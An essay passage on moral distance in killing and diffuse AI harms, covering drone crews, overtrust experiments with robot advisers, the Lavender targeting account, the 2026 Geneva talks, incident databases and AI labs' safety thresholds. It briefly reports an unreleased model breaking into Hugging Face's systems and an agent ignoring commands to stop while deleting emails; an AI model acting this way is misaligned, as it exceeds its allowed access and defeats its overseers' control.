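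These figures count against the idea that drone crews feel nothing, but they do not show that the harm comes from watching victims. Drone crews work long, irregular shifts and go home to their families between strikes, which could be stressful even if they never fired. Pilots of both kinds may hide symptoms from military doctors to keep flying, so the records probably miss some cases.

Distress after a killing does not show that the decision to kill was hard, because a crew member may fire without hesitation on an officer's orders and still have nightmares for years. To learn whether watching targets on camera makes crews less likely to fire, researchers would have to compare crews' decisions after days of watching a target with their decisions after only a brief view. They would also have to allow for the better evidence that long surveillance gives a crew about who the target is.

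Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once launched, could undo whatever closeness the cameras have created. An early example is Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb that searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of public opinion on such weapons, notes that the people who launched the Harpy can no longer override it once it finds a matching signal. If weapons attacked people in the same way, there might be nobody watching the targets at all.

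### Advice from a robot

A less drastic change is to have a machine advise a person, who still makes the decision. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to such advice in two preregistered experiments with 558 participants in total.

Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds apiece, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed. They could then keep or change their answer before firing a missile or withdrawing.

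The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In fact its advice was random.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

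The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen, and participants still changed about 65 per cent of their answers when a box-like machine that responded only by text disagreed with them.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a summary by the university where Holbrook works, reports that final answers fell to about 50 per cent correct, but that figure covers only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half of the rounds almost everyone kept their first answer, so overall accuracy must have been about 63 per cent in the first experiment and 53 per cent in the second. Bad advice therefore reduced accuracy less than the 50 per cent figure suggests, but it still made people worse at telling civilians from enemies.

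These results are about deference, or letting an adviser's judgement replace one's own, and do not show an effect of distance from the victim. Every participant was equally far from the imaginary people on the ground and saw the same kind of images, and only the advice varied. If distance had caused the changes in their answers, participants should have become more willing to kill, but they also called off attacks when the robot told them that a target was civilian. They were more reluctant to change an answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally".

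Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more often. For someone with that belief, giving way can be reasonable. Suppose a participant thinks she is right 70 per cent of the time and the robot 80 per cent. If they make their mistakes independently, then when they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 per cent.

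She should therefore change her answer. Her mistake would be having rated the robot so highly with no evidence of its accuracy. Participants in the second experiment did this, rating the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9.

Before the simulation, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. Participants said they took the task seriously, but they still followed random advice. Vivid reminders of the victims evidently do not protect people from bad advice. The reminders may have helped a little, but every participant saw the pictures, so there is no way to tell. The experiments also had no human adviser, so people might defer just as much to a confident colleague.

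### Names on a list

Military officers already approve targets picked by software. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases.

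The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The military had the name of everyone on the list, but nobody knew which names were mistakes. The wrongly listed people were therefore both named individuals and statistical victims of the software's error rate, much like the users whose account numbers were in the symptom checker's unopened log.

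Physical distance cannot explain the 20-second approvals, because Israel is small and the officers were probably within a few hours' drive of Gaza. Perceptual and causal distance were both large, which fits the theory. But the officers also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, and they were working soon after the attack of 7 October 2023, when many Israelis wanted revenge. Deference to the software could also have led to quick approvals. The officers' account shows that quick approval can happen but doesn't establish its cause.

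Renic and Schwarz place autonomous weapons in a longer history of what they call systematic killing, in which officials sort people into categories and divide the work so that nobody feels responsible. They give the example of the Boer War, in which the British organised sweeps like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. They argue that with autonomous weapons, the commander and the operator also become parts of a machine and lose some of their ability to judge what they are doing.

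Their history supports a claim about categories and divided responsibility better than one about physical distance, because the soldiers in those sweeps were physically present. Milgram's participants who left the shocks to someone else come closer to an experimental test of the claim about categories and divided responsibility, with the usual doubts about whether they believed the shocks were real.

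Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that soldiers close to their enemies have committed many atrocities out of fear, rage or hatred. Renic and Schwarz quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that engineers can build machines without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. Others say that a weapon only carries out rules that people have given it, so those people remain responsible. Renic and Schwarz reply that modern systems learn from data instead of simply following rules, that they are unlikely to work reliably in the confusion of war, and that their designers will often learn from mistakes that kill people.

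Both sides could be right about different killings. A machine that cannot hate might prevent a massacre that enraged soldiers would have committed, but also make it easier for calm officials to order thousands of attacks. Which effect is larger depends on how armies use the weapons, so it can't be determined from arguments about distance alone.

### What the public objects to

In simple polls, most people oppose autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites a poll in which about 55 per cent of Americans opposed them and a set of international surveys in which about 61 per cent of respondents did. But people asked only about "killer robots" may be expressing a dislike of war in general.

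In the study's own experiment, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a commander to use in a United Nations-backed operation against insurgents. Neither drone would put a soldier at risk, and the main difference was whether a person or a machine selected the target. The researchers varied each drone's stated risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether participants read that commanders would be responsible for civilian deaths.

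Most participants initially opposed the autonomous drone, but even a slightly lower risk of error produced a large shift in its favour. There was also limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed. If participants had objected mainly to the absence of a human decision, a small gain in accuracy should not have won over so many of them. Some may have opposed the drone at first because they assumed it would make more mistakes.

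Naming responsible commanders did not raise support. This is surprising, because about 53 per cent of opponents in one of the earlier surveys had said the weapons would be unaccountable. Participants may have already assumed that commanders are responsible, or doubted that anyone would punish them.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than elsewhere, but people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, so the sensitivity to errors is not peculiar to Americans. This matters for campaigners who cite public opposition as a reason for a ban, because that opposition may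 weaken if the weapons become more accurate than soldiers.

Another possibility is that people support drone strikes because drones make the targets seem less human. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) distinguishes two ways targets can be dehumanized. Officials can describe enemies as animals, which arouses disgust, or a weapon's display can reduce them to objects or data, which encourages indifference. Lushenko and colleagues designed an experiment that varies the words and pictures used for the targets, and whether a human operator or a machine makes the decision. They planned to run it in the United States and Israel.

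Lushenko expected pictures that present people as objects to have the larger effect. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies*, the abstract of a June 2026 talk, describes the study's design but reports no result, so the prediction should not yet count as evidence.

In two earlier studies by Lushenko's team, changing a target's skin colour, location, sex or role had little effect on Americans' support for drone strikes. But in both studies, support was highest among people who read none of these details. Lushenko suggests that the more the public knows about a target, the less willing it may be to approve the strike. This resembles the identifiable victim effect, with a reluctance to kill in place of a wish to help. However, the details also made the stories longer and could have raised doubts about the target's guilt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of making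 the target seem human.

### Whether remote weapons make force easier to choose

Critics of drones also often claim that remote weapons make governments readier to use force. Lushenko notes that drones let officials avoid some public scrutiny, and cites two security analysts who think drones have become America's "tactic of choice" in more and more situations.

This could happen without any change in how people feel about the victims. Suppose a raid would kill ten enemy fighters, two civilians and three of the soldiers carrying it out, while a drone strike would kill the same fighters and civilians but no soldiers. A government that cared equally about everyone would still find the strike easier to approve, because it would save three lives. In the nuclear-scenario experiments, too, support for a strike rose with the number of American soldiers it would save.

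The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments for a 2018 book and concluded that drones influence Americans' support for force, but that the effects vary. Testing the role of moral distance would require two weapons that are equally accurate and equally safe for the side using them, but that differ in how much the public sees of what happens to the victims. A drone and a crewed bomber flying far above any air defence would come close. If people supported both equally, the appeal of drones would be that they protect soldiers.

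### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed doing so, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026).

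The case for binding rules was partly about who should decide to kill. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second ban would limit causal distance, because a commander would have to be able to foresee what a weapon would do before launching it. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups also urged governments to act before the weapons became too common to regulate easily.

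Around 100 countries backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), two EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting, while France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Because the convention works by consensus, one country could block what more than three-quarters of the members wanted. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and prevented formal negotiations all week.

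Psychological distance does not explain these positions well. An Austrian diplomat is no nearer to the likely victims than an American one. The countries that resisted rules included leading developers of the weapons, which had an obvious reason to avoid limits on them. The countries that wanted rules pressed for them even though there was no famous victim, much as California's legislators did when they passed a law on catastrophic risk.

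At a meeting that ended early on Saturday 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the talks, called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

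Thöni said the next stage should be to work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The text's effect will depend largely on how it defines human control. A rule that only required a person to approve each target would permit an officer to approve a new name every 20 seconds. To prevent that, the rule would have to specify what the officer must know about the target and the minimum time for checking it.

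## Procedures that count harms without named victims

A rule requiring an officer to spend twenty minutes on each target would protect people even if the officer felt nothing for them. Governments and companies already have other procedures for harms that nobody can picture. They put a price on expected deaths, collect scattered reports in one place, or decide in advance which test result will halt a project. Each procedure requires someone to choose what to count, and most of the failures start with that choice.

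### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is what a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Economists often infer it from wages. Suppose people will take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year only if it pays $1,160 more than a similar safe job. Ten thousand such workers receive

10,000 × $1,160 = $11.6 million

in extra pay for one expected death. This is not what any of them would pay to escape certain death, which might be everything they own.

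The US Department of Transportation has published guidance on the value of a statistical life since 1993. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013) revised that guidance after a new review of the research. The department planned to adjust the value every year for prices and real incomes, according to *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Putnam and Coes, 2021). But it left the value unchanged for several years before raising it to $11.6 million under President Biden, according to the Institute for Safer Trucking's *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life*. Prices have risen since, so today's figure is probably higher.

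The symptom checker's 200 expected deaths, valued at $11.6 million each, amount to a loss of $2.32 billion a year, or $58 per user. An official should approve any repair that costs less than that.

It is harder to say how often the number changes a decision. The department uses it in evaluating "some rulemaking initiatives", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, but officials can do the calculation after they have decided. Still, agencies and campaigners think the number is worth fighting over. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. If an adult life is valued at $11.6 million, a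 rule on cots that costs $15 million for each child it saves would pass a cost-benefit test under the 2024 guidance but fail one now.

Wealth causes a different fairness problem. A surgeon might pay $500 a year to avoid a risk, while a cleaner could afford only $50 to avoid the same one, so an agency that used each person's own figure would protect surgeons first. Using one average for everybody is more equal, but if safer products cost more, the cleaner may pay for protection she would rather go without. A single total also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed, which matters to anyone who thinks, as Frick does, that a company must justify a risk to each person who bears it.

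The method also needs a probability. Dudley and Perez, in *Policy Analysis for Uncertain Futures*, doubt that benefit-cost analysis can cope with dangers such as nuclear war or a global pandemic, whose probabilities nobody knows. If the flaw that might kill 200,000 users at once has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so each year, the expected cost is $23.2 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected cost is $2.3 million. When experts disagree this widely, an official can get almost any answer by choosing which expert's estimate to use.

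Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend testing each policy against many possible futures instead of one best estimate, and looking for policies that do tolerably well in most of them. Sending each software update to 1 per cent of users for the first week would be a good candidate, because it has few drawbacks if the flaw never appears and could prevent almost all the deaths if the flaw appears within that week. The method helps officials choose between precautions, but it cannot determine how much they should spend on precautions in total.

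### From single reports to a pattern

Nobody can put a price on a harm without knowing it exists. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes, and he took aviation as his model. People submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors group those about the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor. McGregor says in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the database helped lay the groundwork for the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents. Shared definitions matter because lists that define an incident differently cannot be combined.

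The AI Incident Database records a call in a faked voice as one of a long series of incidents, though the family that gets the call may think it a freak event. The database's editors described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and The Guardian covered their analysis in February 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026). Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to sort the entries.

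The counts are much less reliable than the patterns. RockCyber, a security blog, cites 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. Harm may have grown that fast, or journalists may have become more interested in AI. Editors' choices also affect the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched the local press for more. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how common a harm is.

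Each event also counts once, whatever its size. Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and Google's earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in 2023. Each of these is one entry, and so is a delivery robot's crash into a bus shelter in Chicago. A ranking of harms by number of entries is therefore insensitive to scope.

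Under-reporting does the most damage to knowledge of diffuse harms. Suppose families can trace one symptom-checker death in 50 to the tool, and the press reports a quarter of those. The database would then receive

200 × 1/50 × 1/4 = 1

report a year. The same roundup has 19 entries for invented quotations, false citations and similar failures in formal records. Court filings are public, and opposing lawyers have every reason to check them. A reader comparing the two numbers would conclude that fake citations were the bigger problem.

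Companies could fill many of these gaps, since they hold the complaints and the logs. McGregor thinks they keep quiet because a written record of harm is the evidence opposing lawyers most want. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the legal risk. He advises governments to start by collecting reports of security incidents, which is politically easier. This advice is realistic, but security reports would miss harms such as a wrong answer about chest pain. Legal duties to report also help little while they cover only the most serious cases.

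The database has influenced journalists and standards bodies, but there is little evidence that it changes what companies release. McGregor himself says the network of companies and governments sharing their incidents has not formed as he hoped.

### Deciding before the result comes in

A manager who must judge a worrying test result the night before a launch has a strong motive to find it inconclusive. Several AI companies have therefore published thresholds that state in advance which model abilities would require stronger protections. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a way to create "forcing functions": if a company may not train a model without certain protections, its staff have an urgent reason to build them. Eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development, according to METR's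 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The best-documented case is from August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for a model that reaches the "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, that level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule this out for Astra, a model still in development, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as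 much computing power as the work it monitored.

Astra had harmed nobody when OpenAI acted, and neither had GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved it the following month. But the threshold may not have been the only cause of the slowdown. OpenAI says it slowed its training both because of the threshold and because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause in work on Astra itself followed more directly from the threshold, though the people who ordered it knew about the break-in. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and it launched GPT-6 Astra that month. The threshold changed how OpenAI developed the model but did not stop its release.

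OpenAI acted because it could not rule the danger out, a standard that can change the outcome when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a regulator's limit for symptom checkers is one death a year per 500,000 users. An audit simulates a million users for a year and finds five fatal errors, or 1 in 200,000. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 86,000 and 1 in 620,000, so the audit cannot settle whether the tool exceeds the limit. The company can keep selling the tool if the regulator has the burden of proof, but must withdraw it until a larger audit settles the question if the burden is on the company.

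Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has found such uncertainty normal. In a post about rewriting its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its preset thresholds turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Even so, the company says the thresholds led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

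Anthropic has also changed a threshold more than once. The current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two would have, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026 the company decided that the threshold would not apply if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools restored it to normal. The tools would have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without them, but Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

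That is a sensible reading, but the company interpreting the rule was also the one that had to obey it. In this case the change did not let the company avoid the rule for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic is now committed to less than under its earlier policy, which promised to keep risk acceptably low whatever competitors did. Since February 2026, the company has promised to delay development for safety only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong protections. If a risk report on a model that meets the threshold leaves out important information, Anthropic must also get an outside review of the report. Anthropic argues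 that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, accepts that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Outsiders also have little means of checking whether companies keep their commitments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that company's April 2026 update, finds that its framework also relies on internal judgement.

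Diffuse harms mostly fall outside these frameworks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, a reason thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI planned to rely on its terms of service and to watch for misuse after release (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's policy concerns existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, so 200 deaths a year from bad medical advice would not trigger it. A company could adopt a limit like the regulator's in the example above, and a death rate is easier to define than runaway acceleration.

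### Rehearsing a decision

A threshold works only if somebody foresaw the danger. For other emergencies, Keeney, Gregory and Slovic (2025) propose in *Proactively Planning for Possible Future Crises* that government officials do part of the thinking beforehand by identifying the main features of the decision they might face, stating what they want to achieve, and drawing up promising options.

Suppose a health ministry is preparing for the possibility that an audit will find a popular medical chatbot dangerous. It would first work out who has the power to withdraw the product and how fast. To find their objectives, officials can keep asking "why is this important?", a technique The Conversation describes for floods. They might begin with "withdraw dangerous tools" and realise that their underlying aim is fewer deaths, including among people who have no doctor and would get no advice without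 the tool. That aim suggests options between a ban and doing nothing, such as making the tool tell everyone with chest pain to go to a hospital.

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a crisis as a facilitator gives them updates. Facilitators learn to test assumptions and draw out information that only one participant has, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests considering these facilitation methods for nuclear decisions. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente also propose listing "do not launch" on the same page as the strike options and adding checklists, independent challenges and deliberate delays.

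There is better evidence that procedures affect decisions than that these particular procedures improve them. Changing the list of options affects how many people choose a nuclear strike, but does not always reduce the number. Keeney, Gregory and Slovic illustrate their method with case studies and do not measure its effect. Controlled evidence that exercises improve decisions in a real crisis is lacking, and officials may leave an exercise more confident but no better prepared. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing half of a country's regional health departments to rehearse the chatbot case. Six months later, they could send every department a realistic test warning about a different product and have judges score the responses without knowing which departments had rehearsed.

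Exercises also tend to feature sudden disasters, because a scenario needs an opening event. The symptom checker's 200 deaths have no clear starting date, and no urgent call alerts anyone to them. An exercise about them would have to begin with a dull report that participants might be tempted to put aside, and it would be worth practising how to respond to one.

### What one story can prove

Personal testimony is often the first sign that a harm exists. Halloran's screenshots would let engineers repeat her conversation and find the fault, which they could not do from a rate of 1 in 200,000 alone. Atherton's list includes an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta alignment director's emails despite her commands to stop. If the report is accurate, this one case is enough to show that an agent can ignore a command to stop.

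A news story can be evidence of how many people were harmed, depending on how often similar cases become public. Suppose one case in 200 is reported. If the symptom checker harms 200 people a year, the chance of at least one story is about 63 per cent. If it harms two, the chance is about 1 per cent. Halloran's story would therefore be strong evidence of many unreported victims. But nearly every death caused by a robotaxi makes the news, so most years would have at least one story whether robotaxis killed two people a year or 200. One story is therefore weak evidence of the total.

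Stories misdirect effort when people treat the most reported harm as the largest. The summer 2026 roundup has two entries about scammers who sent owners AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs, and only five in its whole category for jobs, pricing and profiling. A missing dog makes a better news story than a secret score that keeps someone from getting a job interview, though such scoring may affect far more people.

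A story can also lead to a repair that is too narrow. If 30 of the 200 deaths involve chest pain, the company could correct its advice on chest pain, announce that what happened to Halloran cannot happen again, and do nothing about the cause of the other 170 deaths. Legislators who hear her testify should ask what else the same fault affects.

### Advice for policymakers, laboratory leaders and the public

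Policymakers should ask for an expected death toll, with a range, for any AI product that gives medical or safety advice to millions of people. The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that such figures lead to rule changes is indirect. Policymakers should also pay for audits of randomly chosen conversations, since voluntary reports will miss most diffuse harm. This follows from how reporting works and needs no psychological experiment to support it. Exercises are probably worth trying because they are cheap, but officials should measure the results before making them compulsory.

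Leaders of AI laboratories should set limits for common harms as well as catastrophic ones, and let outsiders run the tests. The Astra case shows that a threshold can interrupt a company's work, though it is a single case, reported by the company itself. The argument for outside testing rests more on the companies' obvious conflict of interest than on data. When a company changes a threshold, it should publish how its existing models would have scored under both the old and new wording, so readers can see whether the change allowed a model to pass that would otherwise have failed.

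People who hear a frightening story about AI can ask how many people use the product and how likely such a case was to become known. Those who have been harmed can save the conversation and report it to an incident database, where even one well-documented case may help expose a fault. The public does not need to try to feel closer to the danger, since even personalised AI-written stories that produce that feeling do not reliably change what people support.
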